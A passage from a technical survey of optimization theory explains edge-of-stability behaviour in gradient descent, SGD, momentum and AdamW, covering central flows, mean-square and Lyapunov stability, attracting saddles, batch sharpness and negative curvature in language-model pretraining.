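| 0.02 | +0.0029 |
| 0.10 | +0.0015 |
| 0.141 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.0030 |
| 0.30 | −0.0105 |

The two forces on y balance when x oscillates with size √(2ε) = 0.141. Larger oscillations pull y back below 6.67, where x shrinks. The quantity ½(y − 6.67)² + ¼x² − ε ln|x| stays roughly constant over a cycle, so we can use it to calculate the size of the swings. If x oscillates with size 0.02 when y passes the threshold, the oscillation grows to about 0.34, and y swings between about 6.50 and 6.84.

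This quantity, which acts as the energy of the cycle, is only approximately conserved. Berthier calculated that it changes slowly, at a rate proportional to 2 − 9ζ². With ζ = 0, each cycle is slightly larger than the last, and the growth levels off only at sizes where the calculation no longer applies. If |ζ| is above about 0.47, the cycles shrink and y settles close to 6.67.

The reason is that ζ makes one wall of the valley steeper than the other. With ζ = 1 and an oscillation of size 0.141, the midpoint lies about 0.003 towards the gentler wall, where the curvature is lower by 0.009. Larger oscillations move the midpoint further and lower the curvature more, which damps them. Neural networks seem to behave like the damped case as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. Berthier does not establish what in the networks' loss causes the damping.

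### The central flow

The two-number system becomes much harder to follow when several eigenvalues reach 2/η, which is the more common case. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the difficulty by averaging over the oscillations. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². The average gradient is then ∇L + ½σ²∇S, which suggests that the smoothed path follows

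dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

This differential equation, called the central flow, has one unknown, σ². Below the threshold, oscillations do not last, so σ² = 0 and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising, so σ² = 2α/β, the square of the balance point in the self-stabilization equations. Inserting this value cancels the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If the loss gradient starts to point back into the region, σ² returns to zero and the path leaves the boundary.

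The two-parameter valley cannot show movement along the edge of stability, because y is stuck once it reaches 6.67. Berthier also uses a valley whose floor has two coordinates, y₁ and y₂, with sharpness 3 + √(y₁² + y₂²) and a slight downward slope towards larger y₁. With η = 0.3, the sharpness is below the threshold inside a disc of radius 3.67. From (0, 3), the central flow moves in the y₁ direction until it meets the edge of the disc at about (2.11, 3). It then slides along the circle to (3.67, 0), the point of the disc with the largest y₁. When the flow meets the edge, the loss starts to fall at only 67 per cent of its previous rate. Training can still progress at the edge of stability, but only in directions that do not raise the sharpness.

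Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The loss recorded in an ordinary training run is higher and less regular because the parameters are on the valley walls, not the floor. An oscillation of size x in a direction of curvature 2/η adds ½(2/η)x² = x²/η to the loss, so the average excess is σ²/η, where σ² is the average of x².

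The learning rate η sets both the speed of the flow and the sharpness limit that bounds the allowed region. Doubling η doubles the speed and halves the limit.

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix of average products replaces σ². Three conditions uniquely determine this matrix: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the oscillations must lie in the directions whose Hessian eigenvalue equals 2/η, and the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, since it is a covariance.

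### Testing the central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting points. They tested three image-classification architectures on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence architectures, including a transformer, on an artificial sorting task. In a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow, while its distance from ordinary gradient flow kept growing.

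The match in sharpness is weak evidence, because the flow holds sharpness at 2/η by construction. The oscillations are a better test, because σ² is not fitted to the data. It agreed with the smoothed size of the actual oscillations, even with three eigenvalues at the threshold. The predicted average loss also matched.

The central flow matches gradient descent less closely as the learning rate grows, and at very high rates gradient descent sometimes diverges in mid-training, which the flow never does. Kinks also reduce the flow's accuracy, which declined when the researchers gradually changed a network's activation function from the smooth GELU to ReLU. The flow also tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, but the researchers could not explain why. They could test it only on small networks and datasets because computing it requires the top eigenvectors and third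 derivatives at every stage.

### Three timescales

The averaging argument, presented as a heuristic, assumes that the oscillations are fast compared with everything else. Berthier looked for a setting in which it becomes exact. In that setting, the loss has the form g + εh, where g is a valley with many minima and εh is a weak slope along its floor. The smaller ε is, the steeper the walls are relative to the slope.

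Three processes then run at different speeds. The oscillation across the valley reverses at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and noticeable movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The oscillations and the swings in sharpness are both proportional in size to √ε, so they vanish as ε approaches zero, leaving the central flow.

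Berthier derives this with the method of multiple scales, a standard technique. It treats the three speeds as independent time variables, expands the path in powers of √ε, and rejects any term that would grow without bound. The method produces plausible equations but does not prove that the remaining terms are small. Berthier calls the approach "formal rather than rigorous" and describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The results also assume that the limiting path exists and never leaves the region below the threshold.

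That last assumption can fail. Without the term −εx in the two-parameter example, nothing pushes x away from zero, and x shrinks to an extremely small value while y is still below 6.67. Suppose that with ζ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the size of x is 10⁻²⁰ when y reaches 6.67. It then takes about 325 steps to grow to 0.1, and by then y is about 7.6. This delay makes the correction more violent. In Berthier's run without the term, with ζ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the parameters diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, such as a sideways slope, noise or rounding error.

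The same analysis explains why fluctuations persist once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. A steady oscillation in two directions has two adjustable sizes, but it would have to hold three quantities constant: the curvature in each direction and the coupling between them. Usually this is impossible, so the oscillation keeps changing and balances the forces only on average. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, Berthier observed that the swings in sharpness died down while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then became larger and persisted when a second reached it.

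Three other papers from 2026 propose flows that average only over pairs of steps, so that they still show the slower cycles of self-stabilization. In Berthier's comparison, these flows are as accurate as the central flow or slightly more accurate, but the cycles they predict often have the wrong size or timing.

### Flattening across the valley

Self-stabilization keeps oscillations bounded by moving training along the valley. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) propose that the shape of the valley's walls is enough to bound them. If the curvature decreases with distance from the minimum, the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic, and a growing oscillation eventually reaches a region where it is no longer unstable.

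Ma and colleagues give the example f(x) = (1 + |x|) ln(1 + |x|) − |x|, whose curvature is 1/(1 + |x|). The curvature at the minimum is 1, so the threshold for the learning rate η is 2. At η = 5, gradient descent ends up jumping between about 4.05 and −4.05 instead of diverging. At η = 3 it jumps between about 1.14 and −1.14, and at η = 1 it converges to zero. In both oscillating cases, the curvature averaged from the minimum to the turning point is exactly 2/η. They prove that this happens for every symmetric one-variable function whose curvature falls steadily to zero on both sides, except for a set of starting points with zero length.

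They also plotted the loss of three image classifiers along the gradient direction, after training had nearly stopped making progress, and found that it did grow more slowly than a quadratic. To explain the shape, they built a one-weight ReLU model in which an input of size a contributes a²w² to the loss for small w and a constant 1 once |w| exceeds 1/a. Large inputs therefore produce narrow, steep wells and small inputs produce wide, shallow ones. With three inputs of sizes 1, 10 and 100, the average loss has these curvatures:

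| Distance of w from the minimum | Curvature |
|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 6,734 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 67 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.67 |
| above 1 | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 200, so it is stable in the two outer wells and unstable in the innermost one. Ma and colleagues call such a landscape multiscale. The Hessian at the minimum gives only the curvature there, 6,734, and doesn't describe the outer wells.

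Flattening walls can keep oscillations bounded, but they are not necessary. In Berthier's example with ζ = 0, the loss across the valley is exactly quadratic at any fixed y, yet movement along y still limits the oscillation. The one-variable version also does not explain how the loss keeps falling at the edge. To explain this, Ma and colleagues add a valley of minima with varying flatness and show that the oscillation then drives training towards the flatter ones.

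In *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Litman (2026) derives a condition that includes the effects of both the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Near an isolated minimum, the sign of one number determines whether a small back-and-forth oscillation exists just above the critical learning rate. The number is the fourth derivative along the oscillation, divided by six, minus a term that depends on the square of the third derivatives, and the oscillation exists if the result is negative. Flattening walls make the fourth derivative negative, and the third derivatives can only lower the total.

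However, the formula divides by the Hessian, so a zero eigenvalue makes it unusable. For a valley of minima, Litman considers only the directions across it. This leaves out the drift along the valley floor, which is what mainly restores stability in self-stabilization.

### A proof for modified gradient descent

*Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves a rigorous result, but for two altered versions of gradient descent. One is normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. Because the steps cannot shrink near a minimum, they must overshoot it. The other is ordinary gradient descent on the square root of the loss. The square root of ½λx² is proportional to |x|, so the bottom of the bowl becomes a sharp V, and the steps again overshoot.

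In both cases, Arora and colleagues prove that training with a small learning rate first follows gradient flow to the surface of minima. It then jumps back and forth across the surface while moving slowly along it, in the direction that lowers the top eigenvalue of the Hessian of L. On the loss (1 + x²)y², for example, every point with y = 0 is a minimum with sharpness 2(1 + x²), so training moves slowly towards x = 0. The proof requires occasionally adding a tiny amount of noise, although their experiments worked without it.

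The theorem confirms that oscillation across a valley can produce movement along it without any randomness in the gradients, but it does not cover the setting of the 2021 experiments. The altered algorithms reach the edge of stability because the effective learning rate, or the curvature of √L, grows without limit near a minimum, not because L becomes sharper. They also keep reducing the sharpness of L, whereas plain gradient descent has no tendency to do so once the sharpness is below 2/η and the oscillations have died out.

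### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening, and Berthier builds it into the example by making the loss fall in the direction in which the valley narrows. Litman aims to explain why training reaches 2/η at all, from any starting point. The argument starts from an exact formula. If a step d changes the parameters, the loss changes by

−(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr),

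where r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths over a whole run. Adding up the formula shows that the average of r, with longer steps counting for more, is

2/η − 2(L_start − L_end)/E.

If E grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, this average must approach 2/η. Litman found that it did so in a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates.

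The formula is correct, but its conclusion depends on E becoming infinite. On the loss ½x², with η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the threshold 2/η is 20 and the curvature is 1 everywhere. The squared steps add up to only 0.0526, the loss falls by 0.5, and the formula gives 20 − 19 = 1. More generally, as long as r stays clearly below 2/η, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of its squared length, so E cannot grow without limit. E can therefore become infinite only if the curvature gets close to 2/η, and the formula does not explain why it would.

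In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found some clues to why sharpness rises by approximating gradient flow, which let them study the rise without any instability. Sharpness increased more in narrow networks than in wide ones, more in deep networks than in shallow ones, and more with larger training sets. The result for width agrees with the known behavior of infinitely wide networks, whose Hessian hardly changes during training under a particular scaling of the weights. Cohen and colleagues also traced the rise to the first derivatives of the network's outputs, which kept growing even while cross-entropy was lowering the sharpness.

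Proofs of progressive sharpening exist for special cases, and Damian and colleagues cite one for a two-layer network. For networks in general, the central-flow paper by Cohen, Damian and colleagues described progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained. In September 2026, Berthier still called the question of why training produces such steep valleys largely open. Existing theory explains how gradient descent behaves once a flat direction leads into a narrowing valley, but not why a neural network's loss so often decreases in that direction.

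## Stability when each step uses a random batch

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the multiplier 1 − ηλ changes from step to step. A minimum can then be stable in one sense and unstable in another, even in a model with one parameter.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose a one-parameter model can fit all its training examples perfectly. At that fit, the gradient is zero on every batch, so a run that reaches it stays there. Near the fit, a step with learning rate η on a batch with curvature h multiplies the parameter's displacement from the fit by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.9 or 2.9 with equal probability at each step, the multiplier is 0.1 or −1.9. Half of the batches then cut the distance to a tenth, and the other half move the parameter to the opposite side of the fit, almost twice as far away.

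The average step is stable if the average position converges to the fit. This depends only on the average curvature, so the condition is the same as for full batches. Mean-square stability requires the expected squared distance from the fit to stay bounded. Almost-sure stability requires the distance to shrink to zero with probability 1, which happens when the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the multiplier's size, is negative. The last column of the table gives the learning rate at which each kind of stability ends, as a multiple of the example's learning rate.

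| Kind of stability | Quantity | Value | Result | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step | average multiplier | −0.9 | stable | 1.05 |
| Mean-square | average squared multiplier | 1.81 | unstable | 0.82 |
| Almost-sure | average log of multiplier size | −0.83 | stable | 1.46 |

Typical runs can converge while the mean squared distance grows because a few rare runs move very far from the fit. Over 20 steps, a typical run draws each multiplier about ten times, which shrinks its distance to 0.19¹⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁸, of the initial value. The mean squared distance meanwhile grows by a factor of 1.81²⁰, about 142,000. About 95 per cent of that mean comes from a single sequence, in which all 20 multipliers are −1.9, and this sequence has a probability of one in a million. Only about six runs in 1,000 are further from the fit after 20 steps than they were at the start.

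On a real loss, a run can move so far from the minimum that the linear calculation no longer holds, and it may not return. This is unlikely if the run starts close enough to the minimum. In the example, the average size of the multiplier is 1, so the average distance stays constant. By a standard inequality for such processes, the chance that the distance ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 per cent.

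Strict mean-square stability implies stability of both the average step and typical runs, but neither of those implies the other. At 1.2 times the example's learning rate, the average step is unstable, but typical runs still converge. If ηh were 0 or 3.5 instead, the average step would be stable, with a multiplier of −0.75, but typical runs would diverge. The curvature of the full loss alone therefore does not determine whether training with random batches converges.

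### Mean-square limits on the learning rate

Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E brought mean-square stability to the study of neural networks in 2018. In the restatement by Chemnitz and Engel, a perfect fit is stable if the expected squared distance from it, under the linearized steps, never exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial value. The 2018 paper also gave a test for stability, which a minimum passes if the average of (I − ηH_B)² over batches B has no eigenvalue above 1, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. The expected squared distance then cannot grow in any step, so the minimum is stable. Cohen and colleagues point out that a minimum can fail this test and still be stable. A displacement that grows in one step may turn into a direction that shrinks in the next.

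Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a simple necessary condition: the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, must be at most 2/η. They assume squared error, a perfect fit and batches of one example. Under these assumptions, the Hessian for one example is ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output, and the trace is the average of ‖g‖². For a random displacement with variance 1 in every direction, one step changes the expected squared distance by

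−2η · average of ‖g‖² + η² · average of ‖g‖⁴.

If this is positive, some displacements keep growing in the mean square. The average of ‖g‖⁴ is at least the square of the average of ‖g‖², so stability requires the trace to be at most 2/η. An earlier bound by Chao Ma and Lexing Ying was weaker by a factor equal to the number of parameters.

The full-batch condition applies the same limit, 2/η, to the largest eigenvalue alone. When η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A minimum with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1 meets the full-batch condition, but its trace is 100, so it is unstable in the mean square for batches of one. Many nearly flat directions can therefore make a minimum unstable, although exactly flat ones add nothing to the trace.

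Wu and Su also consider stability of the expected loss, which does not require a nearby minimum. This stability limits the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues to at most a constant divided by η, if the random part of the gradient is strong enough in directions of high curvature.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found the exact limit for any batch size. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ, where d is the displacement from a perfect fit. With N training examples and batches of size B, one step turns Σ into

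Σ − η(HΣ + ΣH) + η²[(1 − p)HΣH + p · average of HᵢΣHᵢ],

where Hᵢ is the Hessian for example i and p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). The term with η shrinks the displacement and the term with η² represents overshooting. Write P for the operation that turns Σ into ½(HΣ + ΣH), and Q for the one that turns it into the expression in square brackets. The fit is stable in the mean square exactly when

η ≤ 2/λmax(P⁺Q),

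where P⁺ inverts P and ignores the directions in which P is zero. For one parameter, the limit is 2m/(m² + pv), where m is the mean curvature and v its variance across examples. With p = 1, this gives the 0.82 in the table.

For a large dataset, p is close to 1/B. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that the limit is the same as for a method that uses a single example with probability p and the full dataset otherwise. They conclude that even moderate batches bring the limit very close to its full-batch value. In the one-parameter example, batches of 32 raise the limit from 0.82 to 1.04, compared with 1.05 for full batches.

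But the conclusion depends on the examples having similar Hessians. Suppose that 1,000 examples have perpendicular output gradients, each of length 1. The full-batch Hessian then has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, so the learning rate limit is 2,000. The limit falls to 64 for batches of 32 and to 2 for batches of one.

The exact formula assumes a perfect fit at which no example's loss has negative curvature. A second version covers minima where the examples' gradients average to zero but are not all zero individually, so the parameters keep moving around the minimum instead of settling. In experiments on MNIST, the formula correctly predicted the limit and its dependence on batch size. The calculation is impractical for larger networks, since even 1,000 parameters require matrices with a million rows and columns. A necessary condition that takes less computation applies the one-parameter formula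 along the top eigenvector of H.

### The Lyapunov exponent decides where training can end

The one-parameter example converges despite its mean-square instability, so the trace bound cannot strictly rule out a minimum as an end point. Chemnitz and Engel therefore base their theorem on the typical run. Let Aₜ be the matrix I − ηH_B for the batch at step t, restricted to displacements across the surface of minima. The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of

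(1/t) log ‖Aₜ ⋯ A₂A₁‖

as t grows. It has the same value for almost every sequence of batches.

They prove that the sign of the exponent determines whether a "regular" global minimum is stable. If the exponent is negative, the minimum is stable in the sense they use for full batches on a connected set of minima. If it is positive, training has zero probability of ending within some neighbourhood of the minimum. Their result does not settle the case where the exponent is zero.

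A minimum is not regular in two cases. In the first, some example has ‖g‖² exactly equal to 1/η or 2/η, so a step on it either erases the displacement along g or reverses it without shrinking it. In the second, the examples split into two groups, with every output gradient in one group perpendicular to every output gradient in the other, as in the case with 1,000 perpendicular gradients. Both cases require an exact coincidence, so almost every minimum should be regular. The more serious restrictions are that the theorem covers only networks with one output and batches of one example, and that it does not extend to cross-entropy, which has no perfect fit.

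The exponent is hard to compute for a real network. It is an average of logarithms when there is one parameter, but with more parameters the effect of each step depends on the direction of the displacement after earlier steps, so one generally has to simulate long products of matrices. Each matrix has as many rows as there are training examples.

Nearly flat directions make the exponent's sign especially hard to determine. With full batches, the exponent is the logarithm of the largest absolute multiplier, which at a stable minimum usually belongs to the flattest curved direction. If that direction has a curvature of 0.0001 and the learning rate is 0.1, the exponent is −0.00001, so an estimate needs an error smaller than 0.00001 to establish the sign. Chemnitz and colleagues compare the difficulty to estimating Lyapunov exponents in chaotic systems. Chemnitz and Engel suggest tracking the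 exponent throughout training, as others have done with sharpness, but don't run the experiment themselves.

### Saddles that attract

Full-batch gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle with a negative eigenvalue, but random batches can change this. At many saddles, the gradients of individual examples cancel only on average, and the resulting noise helps training leave. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies saddles where the noise also vanishes, at least in the directions that could lead away. Network symmetries often create such saddles.

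A network with output uwx has a saddle point at u = w = 0, where the gradient is zero for every example. Near this point, the squared-error loss for one example is approximately a constant minus xy·uw, where y is the target. One step on that example with learning rate η multiplies u + w by 1 + ηxy and u − w by 1 − ηxy. Suppose ηxy is 1.1 for half of the examples and −0.9 for the other half, so their gradients largely cancel on average.

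| Direction | Multipliers | Average multiplier | Average log of multiplier size |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + w | 2.1 or 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.78 |
| u − w | −0.1 or 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.83 |

With full batches, u + w grows by 10 per cent per step and training leaves the saddle. With single random examples, both quantities typically shrink, so runs near the saddle usually converge to it. This happens at learning rates between about 0.20 and 1.32 times the example's. At lower rates the noise is too weak to outweigh the negative curvature, and at higher rates the overshooting is too strong.

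Mean-square stability cannot be used to identify an attracting saddle, because the average displacement follows the full-batch dynamics and grows even while almost every individual run approaches the saddle. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the expected distance to a saddle shrinks to zero only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

One experiment used a network with one hidden unit and mostly random targets. Its loss has a minimum with sharpness 7.7, a flatter one with sharpness 3.0, and a saddle at zero weights. Mean-square theory predicts that raising the learning rate moves training from the sharp minimum to the flat one. Instead, training moved to the saddle from either minimum, and it diverged at still higher rates.

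They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with artificially corrupted labels and found that the sparsity of its layers varied with the learning rate and the amount of noise in a pattern similar to that of the simple models. This is weaker evidence, because noisy labels could produce sparse layers in other ways.

### The edge of stochastic stability

The linear results apply only close to a minimum or a saddle. Over a whole training run with random batches, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower levels. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

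average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B / average of ‖g_B‖²,

where g_B is the gradient on batch B and both averages run over batches. It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along the step that this batch produces. On a quadratic, such a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. The average change is zero when batch sharpness is exactly 2/η.

In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, batch sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η across batch sizes and learning rates. The sharpness of the full loss settled at a lower value.

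A plateau at 2/η does not by itself show that curvature limits training. Random gradients keep the parameters oscillating even in flat regions, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio, with the full Hessian in place of H_B and the full gradient in the denominator, is close to 2/η during any such oscillation. They therefore tested what happens when the batch size is reduced during training. The loss spiked if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, and batch sharpness then returned to that value, but reducing the batch size earlier caused no such spike. This is good evidence that the sharpness of the full loss is not the controlling quantity, because changing the batch size does not immediately change the full loss or its Hessian.

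The theory is less secure, because a theorem stated by Andreyev and Beneventano cannot be true at every perfect fit. They claim that once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially near the current point. In the one-parameter example, batch sharpness is 2.72/η. Reducing the learning rate to 0.78 times its value makes batch sharpness 2.12/η for the new η, which is still above the threshold. But the average squared multiplier is then 0.84, so both distances and gradients shrink. Batch sharpness above 2/η shows only the weaker result that the average step raises the loss on its own batch.

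### Why the full loss stays less sharp

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness of the full loss by adding noise to the self-stabilization equations of Damian and colleagues. If x is the displacement along the top eigenvector and s the sharpness minus 2/η, a step becomes

x → −(1 + ηs)x − ηζ,

where ζ is the gradient noise in that direction, with variance σ². As before, the average of x² must equal 2α/β for sharpness to stay level, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β the strength of the restoring force. The noise now supplies part of that oscillation, so the multiplier must shrink x slightly to compensate. This happens when s is about −ηβσ²/(4α).

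The noise variance σ² is proportional to 1/B, so the gap should be too. In a tanh network with 2/η = 200, sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap was roughly proportional to B⁻¹·²⁷ across batch sizes. In a convolutional network, sharpness dropped more, from 202 with full batches to 131 with batches of 50. Liao and colleagues mainly tested how the gap scales, because its predicted size is sensitive to the measurement of α.

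Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law in their own networks and report that the final sharpness depends on the history of the run. When they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, sharpness did not settle well below 2/η, whereas it does with random batches. This suggests that variation in the batch Hessians, which the noise term ζ leaves out, matters. The comparison is inconclusive because the artificial noise may not have had the same variance along the top eigenvector as the noise from random batches.

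### Momentum can lower the limit

Momentum raises the stability threshold for full batches. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found the opposite effect with small batches in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026). Batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near the full-batch threshold, 2(1 + β)/η, for large ones, with a gradual transition between them. Here β is the fraction of the previous step added to each new one. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these levels are 20 and 380, compared with 200 without momentum.

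Momentum repeats each gradient in later steps with decreasing weight, so its total effect is that of a learning rate of η/(1 − β). When differences between batches dominate, Andreyev and colleagues show that the mean-square limit is approximately the one for ordinary stochastic gradient descent at this larger rate. For one parameter with mean curvature m and variance v between batches, the highest stable learning rate satisfies

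1/η = m/(2(1 + β)) + v/(2m(1 − β)).

In the one-parameter example, a momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit from 1.05 to 2.0 but lowers the mean-square limit from 0.82 to 0.32.

The experiments again include sudden hyperparameter changes during training. With batches of 16, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 caused a loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at a lower level. The networks were no larger than ResNet18, and the data were small colour images. Andreyev and colleagues have no theorem that connects batch sharpness directly to instability under momentum.

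The 2026 paper also defines batch sharpness differently: it averages the ratios computed for each batch, while the 2024 paper takes the ratio of two averages. In the one-parameter example, the 2024 definition gives 2.72/η, which is above the threshold, and the 2026 definition gives 1.9/η, which is below it. The plateaus in the two papers are therefore directly comparable only where the definitions give similar values.

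## Negative curvature and the edge of stability in language-model pretraining

The fourth classical premise is that no eigenvalue is negative. Without it, the condition ηλmax < 2 does not guarantee stability. Language-model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, fits this premise less well than training a small image classifier does. The loss stays well above zero, every step uses a random batch, and the optimizer is usually AdamW, for which stability depends on a different measure of curvature.

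### How adaptive optimizers rescale curvature

AdamW gives every parameter its own step size. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. At each step it subtracts ηm/(√v + ε) from the parameter, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its weight decay also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The values √v + ε form the diagonal of a matrix P, called the preconditioner.

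P usually changes slowly, so we can treat it as fixed for a while. Leaving out the averaging of gradients and the weight decay, one step is θ → θ − ηP⁻¹∇L(θ). In the rescaled coordinates P^(1/2)θ, this is ordinary gradient descent with the Hessian

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

The largest eigenvalue of this preconditioned Hessian, the preconditioned sharpness, replaces λmax. For the loss ½(x² + 10y²), a preconditioner with diagonal entries 1 and 10 makes both curvatures equal to 1, which raises the highest stable learning rate from 0.2 to 2.

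By Sylvester's law of inertia, preconditioning changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, zero or negative, so it cannot remove flat directions or negative curvature. Weight decay adds its coefficient to every preconditioned eigenvalue, but the usual coefficient of 0.1 is negligible beside eigenvalues in the hundreds or thousands.

The averaging of gradients moves the threshold. Let β be the weight of the old average, usually 0.9. Along an eigenvector with preconditioned curvature a, the displacement d then follows

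dₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − (1 − β)ηa)dₜ − βdₜ₋₁.

A perturbation dies away if both roots of p(z) = z² − (1 + β − (1 − β)ηa)z + β have magnitude less than 1. As a grows, one root reaches −1 when a = (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η), which is 38/η for β = 0.9. This threshold is larger than the (2 + 2β)/η of standard momentum because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β.

Jeremy Cohen, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues tested this value in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). With full batches, the preconditioned sharpness typically settled at 38/η. Unlike gradient descent, which cannot stay in regions sharper than its threshold, Adam can keep moving into sharper regions because P adapts to compensate. Training at Adam's edge of stability therefore puts no fixed limit on the ordinary sharpness. In an earlier study, *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021),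 curvature in mid-training stayed well below 2/η with batches of 32 and approached it with batches of 2,048. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same momentum correction and connects violations of the stability condition to sudden jumps in the loss.

### Why one negative eigenvalue is enough

In plain gradient descent, a negative eigenvalue causes divergence at every learning rate, and averaging the gradients does not prevent this. The polynomial p has the value p(1) = (1 − β)ηa, which is negative when a is negative, and p(z) is positive for large z, so p has a root greater than 1. Random batches do not restore mean-square stability, because the average displacement still follows the same recursion.

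The displacement can grow quickly. When the preconditioned sharpness is at 38/η, a negative eigenvalue one hundredth of that size makes the displacement grow by about 17 per cent per step, and one a tenth of that size by about 77 per cent. For plain gradient descent at its threshold, the same ratios give growth of 2 and 20 per cent per step.

Under the quadratic approximation, the loss falls without limit along a direction of negative curvature. A language model's cross-entropy loss cannot go below zero, so the actual curvature must change before the parameters move very far. The quadratic approximation therefore fails along such a direction even when the negative curvature does not harm training.

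### The edge of convexity

Yuhang Cai and colleagues studied this failure in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They measure negative curvature by the ratio

ν = max(0, −λmin)/λmax,

which they call saddleness. For AdamW, both eigenvalues are those of the preconditioned Hessian with the weight decay coefficient added. If the smallest eigenvalue is −850 and the largest is 9,500, ν is about 0.09. Training is at the edge of convexity when λmin is negative but ν is small, in practice at most 0.1. The name refers to the fact that a quadratic is convex, or bowl-shaped, only if it has no negative eigenvalue. Unlike the edge of stability, the definition does not identify a value at which the curvature settles. And by the growth rates above, even a ratio well below 0.1 ruins the quadratic approximation within a few dozen steps.

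Single batches exaggerate negative curvature, so the smallest eigenvalue needs a special estimate. On ten batches at one checkpoint (a saved state of the training run), Cai and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors nearly agreed and the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular. Their estimate adds a trial amount λ to every eigenvalue and repeatedly applies

x → x − s(A_B + λI)x,

with a small step s and the preconditioned Hessian A_B of a fresh batch each time. Batch-specific directions tend to average out. If λ is too small to cancel the negative curvature of the full loss, x grows, and if λ is large enough, x should stay bounded. Repeatedly halving the search interval finds the boundary. The error bound includes a term for the variation between batches, which running more iterations at the same step size does not remove.

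### Simulating the quadratic model

With negative curvature present, every learning rate is unstable on the quadratic model, so a direct simulation cannot show whether the learning rate in use is close to a threshold. Cai and colleagues first compensate by adding a penalty that raises all preconditioned eigenvalues by the estimated size of the most negative one. They then

- freeze the preconditioner at a checkpoint and start from the checkpoint's parameters and momentum,
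- replace each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint,
- run AdamW for 25 or 50 steps at a grid of learning rates, using the same sequence of batches for each, and
- record the smallest learning rate at which the displacement reaches 100,000.

They call this rate the critical learning rate, and they count a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if its critical rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the training rate. In one example, the simulated loss stayed as stable as the real one at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate but diverged at 1.2 times. The definition uses mean-square stability along directions of positive curvature, so the method can detect the stability threshold even when random batches have shifted it from 38/η.

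A few dozen steps can be enough because momentum makes the transition abrupt. With full batches and β = 0.9, a learning rate 10 per cent above the threshold makes the oscillation grow by 77 per cent per step, or more than a millionfold in 25 steps.

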